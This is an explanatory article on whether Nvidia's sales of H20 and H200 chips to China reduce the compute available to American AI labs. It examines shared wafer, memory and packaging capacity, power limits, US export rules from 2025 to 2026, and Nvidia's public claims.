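# Do AI chip sales to China cost American labs compute when US growth is limited by power?

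## What is the dispute, and what does a newcomer need to know to follow it?

AI chips are data-centre processors that train and run artificial intelligence models. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and since 2022 the US government has limited which ones it may sell to China. Most of the argument about those limits concerns what China would do with the chips. A narrower dispute is whether a chip made for a Chinese buyer leaves American AI laboratories with less compute (processing capacity) than they would otherwise have had.

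Suppose Chinese internet companies order 100,000 H200s from Nvidia, a strong chip from its Hopper generation, while an American lab wants Blackwells, the generation after Hopper. The dispute is over whether the Chinese order would reduce or delay the lab's supply of Blackwells. Nvidia has argued since 2025 that its Chinese sales take nothing from American customers. Critics answer that both chips depend on the same scarce factories. But the lab may lack the electricity to run any more Blackwells, which would weaken both positions because losing some of the chips would then do it little harm.

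### From silicon wafer to data centre

Nvidia owns no chip factory. It needs three things from other companies before it has a chip to sell.

TSMC, a foundry in Taiwan, makes almost all leading AI chips. A foundry is a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC prints circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then cuts the wafer into dies. The dies that do the calculating are called logic dies. An H200 contains one logic die, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. The B200, a Blackwell chip, contains two, each about as large as the printing equipment can expose at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*. Hopper and Blackwell both use versions of TSMC's 4-nanometre manufacturing process. Rubin, the next generation, uses a newer 3-nanometre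 process, according to *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a page by the cloud vendor CUDO Compute.

With ordinary memory, a processor this fast would sit idle much of the time because data would arrive too slowly. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make it. An H200 has six stacks and a Rubin has eight.

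TSMC then joins the logic dies and memory stacks in a packaging process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). It mounts them side by side on a base layer whose wiring is fine enough to move terabytes of data between them every second. Data centres can't use either part until TSMC has done this.

The order for 100,000 H200s therefore needs 100,000 logic dies, 600,000 stacks of HBM and 100,000 rounds of packaging. The scarcest input limits the number of finished chips, so a company with dies for 100,000 chips and memory for 80,000 can ship only 80,000. A Chinese order could use wafers that nobody else wanted and still leave American buyers with fewer chips, if it also used memory needed for theirs.

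Finished chips go into servers, and the servers go into a building with network links, cooling and a large supply of electricity. Nvidia estimates that a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual name for this type of chip). That is 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of everything else on the site. The buyer, or the cloud company a lab rents from, has to secure the electricity separately, through a grid connection or generators, often on a quite different timetable from the chips.

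### The chips in question

Four chips come up repeatedly in the dispute. The H20 is a Hopper chip that Nvidia cut down to fit earlier US export limits. The H200 is a full-strength Hopper chip with a large memory. The other two are from the later generations that American labs now buy.

| Chip | Generation and year of supply | Dense FP8 performance, trillion operations per second | Memory | Maximum power draw |
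|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Hopper, 2024 | 296 | 96 GB HBM3 | 400 W |
| H200 | Hopper, 2024 | 1,979 | 141 GB HBM3e | 700 W |
| B200 | Blackwell, 2025 | 4,500 | 180 GB HBM3e | 1,000 W |
| Rubin | Rubin, 2026 | 17,500 | 288 GB HBM4 | 2,300 W |

FP8 is a number format that uses eight bits for each number, and AI developers use it widely. A "dense" speed figure is one that doesn't assume sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros in the data and so doubles its nominal speed. Nvidia advertises the H200 at 3,958 trillion operations per second, which assumes sparsity. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX H200 141GB 700W 8-GPU Board* lists both figures, and the dense one is 1,979. In its Blackwell datasheet, Nvidia (2025) likewise gives the B200 a sparse figure of 9,000, and on its current specifications page Nvidia notes that the dense figure is half the sparse one. For Rubin, however,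 Nvidia lists the dense figure. Comparing the advertised figures would therefore suggest that a Rubin equals 4.4 H200s, when the like-for-like ratio is 8.8.

The H20's performance and memory figures come from Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans*, and its power draw from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024). TweakTown also lists the H100, which has the same logic die as the H200, as 6.68 times as fast as the H20, which matches the dense figures in the table. Rubin's power draw is the least certain entry. CUDO Compute gives 2,300 watts, while AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a weaker source, lists a second setting of about 1,800. The lower setting fits Nvidia's site plan better, since 40,000 GPUs at 2,300 watts would draw 92 of the 100 megawatts, leaving only 8 for cooling, networks and other processors.

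Performance per watt is a chip's computing speed divided by the power it draws. It is about 0.7 trillion operations per second per watt for the H20, 2.8 for the H200, 4.5 for the B200 and 7.6 for Rubin at the higher setting.

### Displacement, and two kinds of shortage

Displacement occurs when a sale to China leaves American customers with fewer, later or weaker chips than they would otherwise have had. It is hard to establish mainly because nobody can observe what Nvidia would have done with the dies, memory and packaging without the Chinese order. Nvidia might have made Blackwell chips for an American lab, left the capacity unbooked, or supplied a customer in another country. For example, it is working on a site in Japan that will take 27,500 Rubin chips. A sale to China could therefore take chips from a customer in a third country rather than from an American one.

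Losing a chip to a Chinese buyer reduces an American company's compute only if the company has the power to run that chip. Suppose a company has the 100-megawatt site described above, which can power 40,000 Rubins. If it has received only 30,000, it is chip-bound, meaning it has spare power and could use more chips immediately. If it has received 50,000, it is power-bound. It has 10,000 chips in storage, and losing half of those to a Chinese buyer would not reduce its compute until it found more electricity.

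Even so, a company limited by power has good reason to care which chips it gets. One megawatt can run about 1,430 H200s or 1,000 B200s, counting only the power the chips themselves draw, and the B200s deliver roughly 60% more computing. If Chinese orders delayed the arrival of more efficient chips, a company with no spare electricity would still lose compute.

### Policy from April 2025 to November 2026

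In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China, which in practice banned the sale. That summer the administration said it would grant licences. By December, according to IFP, it had approved the chip in only limited quantities, and Chinese regulators had banned imports of the H20 and another downgraded Nvidia chip, the RTX 6000D, ostensibly to promote domestic alternatives.

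On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that he would let approved Chinese customers buy the far stronger H200, with the US government taking a 25% charge. Only a month earlier, his administration had decided against exporting a version of Blackwell. On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses chip exports, formalized the change with a rule in the Federal Register (2026) that moved H200-class chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

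Under the BIS limits, a chip qualifies if its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second and its "total processing performance" (TPP) is below 21,000. TPP is roughly dense performance in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. The H200 is under both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The B200 exceeds both, with a TPP of 36,000 and bandwidth of 7,700. Exporters must also certify, among other things, that the sale will not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from American users.

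The new policy covers only exports from the United States, and BIS requires an independent laboratory to test samples there first. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan must therefore cross the Pacific twice to reach a buyer in China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that this detour let Washington collect its charge as a 25% tariff on the chips when they entered the United States.

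Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance. IFP had expected Chinese companies to buy the chip in volume, because China had no rival to it and had not restricted it. Chinese demand for computing kept growing, but the government restricted H200 imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. The first deliveries came only in summer 2026, and by November several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 chips each. Around 600,000 more, six times the order imagined at the start of this section, were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. If those chips took the place of chips for American buyers, they did so when TSMC and the memory makers committed capacity to them, and Beijing's refusal to admit them does not restore that capacity.

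Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still rent access to them over the internet from data centres in third countries. The United States next restricted this through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which BIS filed on 16 November 2026 and which took effect three days later. (BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November.) An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule mostly uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "AI", because an executive order has replaced the term.

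"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H200s or 330 B200s would reach that threshold, a small fraction of a site with 40,000 GPUs. BIS also adds up the compute in data centres that are networked to work as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading Chinese customers across several linked buildings. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their users.

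BIS now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter meets reporting conditions. The agency is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so details may change.

Direct sales to China are only part of the Chinese demand that could displace American labs' orders. A chip in Malaysia that serves a company in Shenzhen uses the same wafers, memory and packaging as one shipped to Shenzhen.

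On 17 November, the day after the filing, Nvidia stopped the direct trade too. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive since Jensen Huang's resignation the week before, told investors that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The timing alone does not show that the rule caused the halt, because the rule deals mainly with computing abroad, while Nvidia halted licensed sales into China itself. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. *英偉達停止向中國出貨Hopper晶片* (2026), from the Hong Kong finance channel now財經, reports total data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter, so the sales to China were about 2% of the total.

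### America's loss and China's gain

Whether China should have these chips at all is a separate question. Someone could oppose H200 sales because they think the chips strengthen Chinese AI companies or the Chinese military, even if American labs lose no compute. Others could accept a small loss of compute in exchange for the revenue or the influence over Chinese developers.

The two matters are easy to confuse because analysts often measure compute as a ratio between the countries. IFP estimated that without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. It calculated that unrestricted H200 exports would shrink that lead to somewhere between 6.7 times and near parity. Some of IFP's scenarios include displacement, because they assume that manufacturers with limited capacity would shift production from Blackwells to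 Hoppers, but most of what IFP describes is China gaining compute.

Chip sales to China can shrink the American lead in new compute without taking any compute from American labs. Suppose that in one year American companies add 100 units of compute and Chinese companies add 4, a ratio of 25 to 1. If Nvidia then sells China 10 more units that displace no American purchases, the ratio falls to about 7 to 1. If those 10 units would otherwise have gone to American buyers, American labs lose a tenth of their new compute, but the ratio falls only a little further, to 6.4 to 1.

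## What did Nvidia claim about American supply in 2025?

Nvidia made its claim in three short statements in the first week of September 2025. It posted the first on X on 2 September, in response to press reports that its Hopper chips had sold out. In the post, which TheFly reprinted, Nvidia wrote that it had "more than enough H100/H200 to satisfy every order without delay". It also said it was "categorically false" that the H20 had reduced its supply of H100s, H200s or Blackwells, and that "selling H20 has no impact on our ability to supply other NVIDIA products".

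On the same day, the US Senate unveiled the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to make chipmakers serve American buyers before exporting advanced chips. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, supported it, arguing that supply was short worldwide, so "every advanced chip sold abroad is a chip the U.S. cannot use". On 4 September, Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction': Nvidia blasts proposed US bill* (2025) quoted Nvidia's answer, "Our sales to customers worldwide do not deprive U.S. customers of anything". A day later Nvidia told Reuters, in a story reprinted as Malaya's *Nvidia says GAIN AI Act would restrict competition* (2025), "We never deprive American customers in order to serve the rest of the world."

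After Trump approved sales of the much stronger H200 in December, Nvidia made the same claim about that chip. It told Reuters that licensed sales to China "will have no impact on our ability to supply customers in the United States".

The H20 was an easier case, at least in the second half of 2025. Washington granted licences for it in August, but Nvidia said in a filing that month, quoted by Capital Brief, that it had not yet shipped any H20s under them. The following quarter it sold about $50 million of them, according to NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), or about 0.1% of its $51 billion data-centre revenue. Sales that small could hardly have delayed any customer's Blackwells. But the September post also covered H20s that Nvidia had made before the April ban, and it gave no figures for those.

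### Four things the claim could mean

A sale to China could have "no impact" on American buyers in at least four senses, and one can hold while another fails.

| Sense | What would make it true |
|---|---|
| No delayed order | Every American order on Nvidia's books arrives on the date Nvidia promised |
| Unwanted stock | The chips for China already exist, and no American buyer would have taken them |
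| No lost capacity | New chips for China use only wafers, memory and packaging that American buyers did not need |
| No higher price | American buyers pay no more for chips, or for rented computing, than they would if China bought none |

Nvidia said it was not delaying orders for H100s and H200s, but it did not say the same about Blackwell, the generation that American labs were then buying. It said only that the H20 had not reduced Blackwell supply, which could be true even if customers were waiting months for other reasons.

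In September, Nvidia did not argue that its chips for China were unwanted stock, although this would have been plausible for the H20, a weak chip designed only for that market. The argument would soon have failed for the H200, because Nvidia was making new ones for Chinese firms. At the CES trade show in January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "H200s are flowing through the line" for those firms, according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis. By 17 March, he said Nvidia was "restarting our manufacturing" for Chinese customers, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China* (2026) reported. From then on, Nvidia's claim about American supply depended on its manufacturing capacity.

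Taken literally, the 4 September statement covers manufacturing capacity. Nvidia could not truthfully say that its foreign sales deprive Americans of nothing if those sales used wafers that American buyers needed. The next day's wording is narrower, because a company can leave one customer with fewer chips without having taken them "in order to" serve another. Nvidia gave no figures for wafers, memory or packaging in either statement, and it did not explain how it would keep the two markets' supplies apart or mention what American buyers pay.

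It is also somewhat unclear who counts as an American customer, because many labs do not buy from Nvidia directly. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in November that the company supplied OpenAI through Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Nvidia could therefore fill all of Microsoft's orders while OpenAI was still waiting for compute. Nvidia's sales by country do not resolve the question either. It billed $10.1 billion to Singapore in one quarter of 2025, but 99% of the export-controlled data-centre computing revenue in that figure came from customers based in the United States, according to Fortune (2025).

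### How Nvidia can fill every order during a shortage

Suppose Nvidia can deliver 100,000 chips in a quarter and American buyers want 150,000. It accepts orders for 100,000 and quotes delivery the following quarter for the other 50,000. If a Chinese company has already ordered 20,000 chips that need the same production capacity, Nvidia can promise the Americans only 80,000 this quarter and quotes the later date for the other 70,000.

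In both cases Nvidia can deliver every order on the promised day. With the Chinese order, American buyers have 20,000 fewer chips that quarter, but no delivery has to be late, because Nvidia quotes them later dates and they cut orders or don't place them in response.

Huang described a system much like this to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026, in *Jensen Huang*. Nvidia first works out forecasts with its customers, because chips and data centres both take a long time to build. A customer must also place a purchase order to get chips. Nvidia then fills orders "first in, first out", except that if a buyer's data centre isn't ready or the buyer is missing other components, Nvidia may serve someone else first to keep its own output moving.

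Patel asked why Nvidia didn't simply sell to the highest bidder. Huang called that bad business practice and said Nvidia never does it. He said the company quotes a price and keeps to it even if demand "goes through the roof". He also rejected Patel's suggestion that Nvidia spreads scarce chips among newer cloud companies, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, to keep them in business. Outsiders can't check his account because they don't have access to Nvidia's order book.

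Huang described a queue in which the buyer's nationality plays no part, so a Chinese order placed in March would come ahead of an American one placed in April. Later in the interview he said that Nvidia makes sure US labs are the first to hear about its best technology and "have the first chance to buy it". The two remarks are consistent if early notice lets the labs order early. But a first chance to buy Rubins doesn't give a lab a claim on capacity that Nvidia has already committed to H200s.

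The exception for unfinished sites might favour Chinese buyers. Huang told Patel that China has data centres "sitting completely empty, fully powered", while the United States is short of energy. An American lab whose site is late loses little by waiting for chips, unless Nvidia has none left when the site opens.

A chip shortage could make American labs pay more for computing even if Nvidia doesn't raise its prices. When a seller keeps its price fixed during a shortage, its customers wait longer instead. But the cloud companies that buy the chips can raise their own prices, and the labs that rent from them then pay more. "Spot pricing is skyrocketing," Huang said in a speech on 16 March 2026, published as NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026). Spot prices are what customers pay for computing at short notice. Demand was climbing everywhere, so Chinese orders may not have caused any of that rise.

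### "Sold out" and "going to be short"

Nvidia's September post seems to conflict with what the company told investors. On an earnings call the week before, Huang said that "the buzz is, everything is sold out", including H100s and H200s, and that large cloud companies were renting capacity from one another. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says its H100/H200 GPUs are not sold out* (2025) concluded that supply could not be both scarce and sufficient.

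The two remarks can both be true because one concerns chips already online and the other concerns new orders. In the post, Nvidia said that its cloud partners "can rent every H100/H200 they have online", and that this did not prevent it from filling new orders.

The explanation leaves unclear why cloud companies didn't buy more Hoppers, if they could rent out every one they owned and Nvidia had more ready to ship. They may have preferred to wait for Blackwells or had no data center space with power left. Either reason would help Nvidia's case, because selling China a chip that American companies have declined takes nothing away from those companies.

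Kress told investors much the same on 19 November. "The clouds are sold out," she said, and the GPUs that customers had already installed were "fully utilized", including the old Ampere generation. She too was describing chips in use, which is consistent with Nvidia delivering new orders on time. But her remark makes it harder to believe that Nvidia had good chips that no American had a use for. If A100s that Nvidia shipped six years earlier were still fully utilized, customers would presumably have used new H200s at any site with spare power.

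By March 2026 Huang was talking about new chips as well. In the speech on 16 March he forecast at least $1 trillion of demand through 2027, up from his earlier forecast of $500 billion through 2026, and then said, "In fact, we are going to be short." He may have meant only that the forecast was too low, since his next sentence was "I am certain computing demand will be much higher than that", but on its own the remark sounds like an admission that Nvidia would run out of chips.

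Even without that line, Huang's other remarks are evidence of a shortage. "You couldn't find a GPU if you tried," he said in the same speech. PC Gamer reported that he also told a Morgan Stanley conference that month that it was "fantastic for us" that everything was scarce, because constrained customers have to choose the best. When Patel mentioned years of scarcity at the start of a question in April, Huang agreed: "We have a shortage of GPUs."

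This doesn't prove the September post false. The post described Nvidia's stock of Hoppers, whereas Huang was speaking seven months later about GPUs in general. Hoppers had also become a small part of Nvidia's business, bringing in about $2 billion of the $51 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter that Kress reported in November. But Nvidia's assurance that it had plenty of H200s applied to one moment in 2025, so it cannot justify the sale of H200s that Nvidia manufactured for China during the 2026 shortage. Nvidia gave Reuters a different reason for those sales: "we continuously manage our supply chain".

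### Nvidia's best reply

Nvidia can answer that its plan supplies everyone who orders, even if there is a shortage relative to everything buyers might want. Huang came closest to this argument in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), recorded right after the March speech. Asked whether power or chip factories were holding the industry back, Huang thought it was close on everything and said, "You couldn't double anything, really." But he said Nvidia had planned with a couple of hundred suppliers for a very big year, and for another after it, and could support all the demand he saw on the horizon. He most wanted "land, power, and shell", meaning sites, electricity and buildings, to be ready sooner.

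On this view, Nvidia can plan for Chinese orders and give them their own capacity. Some evidence suggests it intended to. One unnamed source in the Reuters report on the H200 said Nvidia had told Chinese clients that it would add production capacity for the chip and open orders for that capacity in the second quarter of 2026.

Some outsiders also thought supply was adequate. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in July 2025 that there were "more than enough chips" for American aims over the next couple of years. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cites him to argue that the bill addressed a nonexistent problem. After Trump approved H200 sales, Charlie Dai of the research firm Forrester predicted "some allocation pressure" but minimal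 disruption to prices or delivery times for most business customers outside China, according to Network World's *US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China*.

Neither opinion is strong evidence about American supply in 2026. Kratsios spoke eight months before Huang said that nobody could find a GPU. Dai based his forecast partly on China favouring its own chips, and he was discussing ordinary business customers, who need far fewer chips than a lab training frontier models.

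The harder problem for Nvidia's claim is that if its suppliers can produce more for a Chinese order while American buyers are waiting, they could perhaps have produced more for the Americans instead. Adding capacity for China leaves American buyers no worse off only if that capacity could not have made the chips they wanted, or if they already had as many as they could use.

When Patel pressed Huang on how sales to China keep the United States ahead, Huang answered that Americans get a better product: "We've got Vera Rubin for the United States." Rubin and the H200 are different chips, but Nvidia relies on the same foundry and the same small group of memory makers for both.

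## Do chips for China and chips for American labs use the same factory capacity?

Chips from the same supplier don't necessarily compete for machines or parts. If TSMC made H200s on machines that it could never use for Blackwells or Rubins, a Chinese order would not reduce the number of chips American labs get, however long the labs had been waiting. The dispute therefore depends partly on how easily TSMC and the memory makers can use the same machines and parts for different chips.

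IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) is the most detailed public comparison. It argues that a Chinese order takes capacity from American users only if both sets of orders need at least one of the same inputs, that input is scarce, and it would otherwise have gone into chips for Americans. The first condition depends on how the chips are made, and the other two depend on the market.

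IFP distinguishes unit rivalry from capacity rivalry. In unit rivalry, two chips need the identical part, so every one that goes into an H200 leaves one fewer for the other chip. In capacity rivalry, the chips use different parts made on the same equipment, so the H200 takes supply from the other chip only if the manufacturer shifts production from that chip's part to the H200's.

IFP defines capacity rivalry broadly. Two chips are rivals if they share roughly 70% or more of their manufacturing equipment, or if the manufacturer is converting lines from one to the other, whatever the overlap. By that standard, nearly all advanced AI chips compete with others for some manufacturing capacity. The speed and cost of switching production matter more than whether two chips count as rivals. IFP describes its classifications as its best technical judgement, since manufacturers keep their exact processes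 secret.

### Logic wafers

TSMC makes the H200's logic die on its 4N process and Blackwell's on 4NP. Both processes are customised for Nvidia from TSMC's 4-nanometre process, which belongs to its 5-nanometre family. TSMC can use the same blank wafers and most of the same machines for either chip, but once it has printed H200 circuits on a wafer, it can't turn that wafer into Blackwells.

The overlap is especially large for 4N and 4NP. According to IFP, processes in the 5-nanometre family use the same type of transistor and the same core machines for printing, etching and depositing material. They differ in settings such as the temperature and pressure at each step, so TSMC can switch a line between them without replacing its main tools. The two processes also share buildings, chiefly Fab 18 in Taiwan, where TSMC makes the H100's die, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. The H200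 and Blackwell therefore compete for wafers almost one for one.

Rubin is further removed because it needs a 3-nanometre line. The main evidence that TSMC can shift older capacity to 3-nanometre production comes from its chief executive, C.C. Wei, on the *Q2 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025). He said that the 7-, 5-, 3- and forthcoming 2-nanometre generations have about 85% to 90% of their tools in common, so moving capacity between them is "not free, but it's much easier". He added that TSMC was already using 7-nanometre capacity to support 5-nanometre production and converting 5-nanometre capacity to 3-nanometre.

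An analyst from Goldman Sachs suggested on that call that the conversion to 3 nanometres was mostly complete. If so, making H200s on a 4-nanometre line would not have delayed any Rubins. But a year later, on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the company was still converting 5-nanometre tools in Taiwan to make 3-nanometre chips.

A long run of H200s for China could therefore delay Rubins, because TSMC can't convert a line while it still needs it for 4-nanometre chips. New 3-nanometre factories will eventually make conversion less important, but they take years to build. TSMC expects to start production at its second Arizona plant in the third quarter of 2027 and at an additional plant in Tainan in the first half of 2028 (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*).

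Wei's percentage is the share of tools in common, but the number of Rubins a spare 4-nanometre line would yield also depends on which tools limit output. If TSMC is short of tools from the remaining 10% to 15%, freeing a 4-nanometre line would help less than the overlap suggests. Moving tools from 5 to 3 nanometres also costs enough that TSMC lists it among the drags on its profit margin in StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2024 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2024), a transcript of an earlier call.

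Counting one H200 wafer as both a lost Blackwell and a delayed Rubin would also be double counting, because without the Chinese order, TSMC could have kept the line on Blackwells or converted it for Rubin, but not both at once.

H200s should compete less with Blackwell for wafers as American labs move to newer chips. In July 2025, Wei expected AI products to move from 4 to 3 nanometres over roughly the next two years. After that, H200s would compete for wafers with American AI chips mainly by slowing the conversion of 4-nanometre capacity to 3-nanometre. The move was far from complete in mid-2026. In the second quarter, the 5-nanometre family brought in 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue, down from 36% a year earlier, while the 3-nanometre share rose from 24% to 30%.

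### Memory

Memory is the part that the H200 and a leading American chip come closest to having in common. Both the H200 and the B200 use HBM3e, the generation before the HBM4 in Rubin, in "8-high" stacks of eight memory dies each.

Independent evidence supports this for the B200. TechInsights (2025), a company that takes chips apart to study them, found eight SK Hynix stacks in one, each with eight memory dies. Semiconductor Digest calculates from the total of 192 gigabytes that each die holds 3 gigabytes, or 24 per stack. The market research firm TrendForce gives the same figure for 8-high HBM3e generally. Six such stacks come to 144 gigabytes, just above the 141 that Nvidia advertises for the H200. (It lists slightly less than the physical total for the B200 too.)

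Nvidia can put any 8-high stacks it holds in either H200s or B200s without asking a memory maker to change anything. IFP therefore expects a Chinese order to affect the B200 sooner than it affects chips that compete only for equipment. Based on the number of stacks in each chip, IFP estimates that an H200 could displace up to 0.75 of a B200.

However, the memory stacks may not be perfectly interchangeable. Each stack provides 800 gigabytes per second in the H200 and about 960 in the B200, calculated by dividing each chip's memory bandwidth by its number of stacks. If memory makers sort stacks by speed, some that are too slow for a B200 might still work in an H200. Using those stacks in H200s for China would not reduce the number of B200s available to American buyers.

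Not every Blackwell chip uses 8-high stacks either. At one point IFP says the B200 uses 12-high stacks, which contradicts its own calculation and the TechInsights teardown. It probably means the B300, the later flagship of the Blackwell generation. A chip built for 12-high stacks can't take 8-high ones, so the B300 would compete with the H200 for factory capacity but not for the same finished stacks.

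Even so, 8-high and 12-high stacks share much of the same capacity. Both use the same HBM3e dies, so the 24 dies in three 8-high stacks could make two 12-high stacks instead. The main extra work is grinding the dies thinner so that twelve fit in the space of eight. IFP reports that SK Hynix does this on the same production lines, with the same grinding and bonding equipment.

Whether H200s, which use HBM3e memory, share memory production capacity with Rubins, which use HBM4, depends on the manufacturer. SK Hynix and Micron, which together have close to 80% of the HBM market, each use one process for both HBM3e and HBM4 memory dies. When either company makes fewer dies for H200s, it can start more for Rubins on the same line. Samsung, which has most of the rest of the market, makes its HBM4 dies on a newer process than its HBM3e dies.

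Samsung's HBM3e and HBM4 still share some equipment later in production. Every HBM maker connects the layers by etching vertical channels through the dies and filling them with copper. IFP says HBM3e and HBM4 use the same etching, grinding and deposition tools at this stage, though the channels are spaced differently. The makers then bond the dies together, again with some of the same equipment for both generations.

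How much H200 production reduces HBM4 output therefore depends on the slowest stage of production. According to IFP, bonding limits SK Hynix's output at least as much as its memory wafer supply does, because almost all its bonding machines come from one company, Hanmi. If so, spare memory wafers would add little to its HBM4 output unless it also had spare bonding machines.

### Packaging

Hopper and Blackwell use different versions of CoWoS. TSMC packages the H200, a Hopper chip, with CoWoS-S, in which the wiring layer under the dies is a single slab of silicon. It packages Blackwell and Rubin with CoWoS-L, in which small silicon bridges sit inside a layer of organic material. TechInsights identified the B200 as the first commercial product to use CoWoS-L.

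The two methods share equipment for cutting dies, bonding them and attaching the finished assembly to its base. They differ most in how TSMC makes the wiring layer, so a line set up for one can't simply switch to the other. But TSMC has moved capacity between them before. Early in 2025 Huang announced that Nvidia was shifting from CoWoS-S to CoWoS-L for Blackwell. Analysts cited by IFP expected CoWoS-L to grow from 35% of total CoWoS capacity in the first quarter of that year to 45% in the second. If they were right, the mix changed substantially within months.

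The chips that compete with the H200 for CoWoS-S packaging come from companies other than Nvidia. They are AMD's MI355X and the TPU v7, an AI chip that Google designs for its own data centres. The TPU v7 also uses the same 8-high HBM3e memory stacks as the H200, so it competes with the H200 for two of the three inputs, packaging and memory.

Nvidia's September 2025 assurance was only about its supply of other Nvidia products. Even if it is true, a Chinese order could take a packaging slot from Google and so reduce the compute that Anthropic rents from Google. If TSMC had no spare capacity, the extra H200 capacity that Nvidia reportedly promised Chinese clients would also have come out of another customer's share.

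The customer that loses wafers may not be an AI company. IFP notes that if Apple lost them, people buying iPhones and Macs would be the ones to lose out. All these companies share one supply of wafers, as Wei confirmed in July 2026 when an analyst asked about the balance between AI accelerators and ordinary processors. He replied that both use the same kind of leading-edge technology, and that TSMC works with its customers to divide the wafers between them.

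H200s for China may mostly bypass TSMC's own packaging lines. In a footnote, IFP cites unnamed industry sources who said that Amkor, an American packaging company with the right to use TSMC's CoWoS technology, was handling most of the packaging. IFP says this probably eases the load on TSMC, but that Amkor's own capacity is unknown. If Amkor used lines that chips for American labs could not use, those H200s would not take packaging capacity from the labs, though they might still compete with them for wafers and memory.

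That seems to have become less likely during 2026. In July Nvidia and Amkor agreed to expand packaging in Asia and the United States, which Amkor (2026) presented as support for critical AI infrastructure. The trade newspaper DIGITIMES reported the same month that Amkor was moving other work to Vietnam to free Korean cleanrooms for AI packaging. In August it reported that TSMC was sending more of the first stage of CoWoS to outside packagers. A company that takes on this work can use capacity that would otherwise go to H200s to package chips for Americans.

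### The H20

The H20 set off the argument in 2025, but it had less in common with Blackwell than the H200 does. It has the same Hopper logic die as the H100 and H200, with much of its computing power switched off, and the same CoWoS-S packaging. Each H20 therefore used a logic die and packaging that could have gone into an H100 or H200. It also competed with Blackwell for the factory capacity needed to make logic dies and package them.

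The H20 has 96 gigabytes of HBM3, the memory generation before HBM3e. That most likely means six stacks of 16 gigabytes each, because TechInsights' *SK hynix H5VG7HMD83X020R D1z 16 Gb HBM3 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* describes that arrangement in another version of Hopper. The H100 uses five stacks of the same size. SemiAnalysis explains that the sixth position usually holds blank silicon, which supports the package.

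The H20 therefore competed for memory units with the H100, which American labs were ordering less by 2025, and not with the H200 or B200, which needed HBM3e. TechInsights identified the HBM3 dies in the Hopper chip it examined as coming from SK Hynix's "1z" process, whereas IFP says SK Hynix makes HBM3e on the later "1b" process. If the H20's memory came from the same source, it competed only weakly with Blackwell's memory for SK Hynix's die-making capacity, and more directly for its stacking capacity.

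Nvidia made enough H20s for their use of wafers and packaging to matter. IFP's December 2025 report cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia made a million H20s in 2024, out of 3.5 million Hoppers. Based on sales in the first half of 2025, IFP estimated another 460,000 H20s for that year. Those 460,000 needed about as much logic silicon as 230,000 B200s, since a B200 has two dies of similar size. But some of them may have used dies with too many defects to sell as H100s, and those would have displaced little production of other chips.

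Nvidia's denial that the H20 had reduced its supply of other chips is easier to believe for the months just before September 2025 than for the start of the year. On TSMC's July 2025 call, after Washington had said it would license the H20 again, an analyst asked Wei whether the change would raise his forecast, and he said TSMC had not yet received a signal from its customer. Nvidia was apparently not asking for new H20 wafers then. Earlier H20s used the same wafer and packaging capacity as chips for American customers, so for those Nvidia's denial holds only if some of that capacity was spare.

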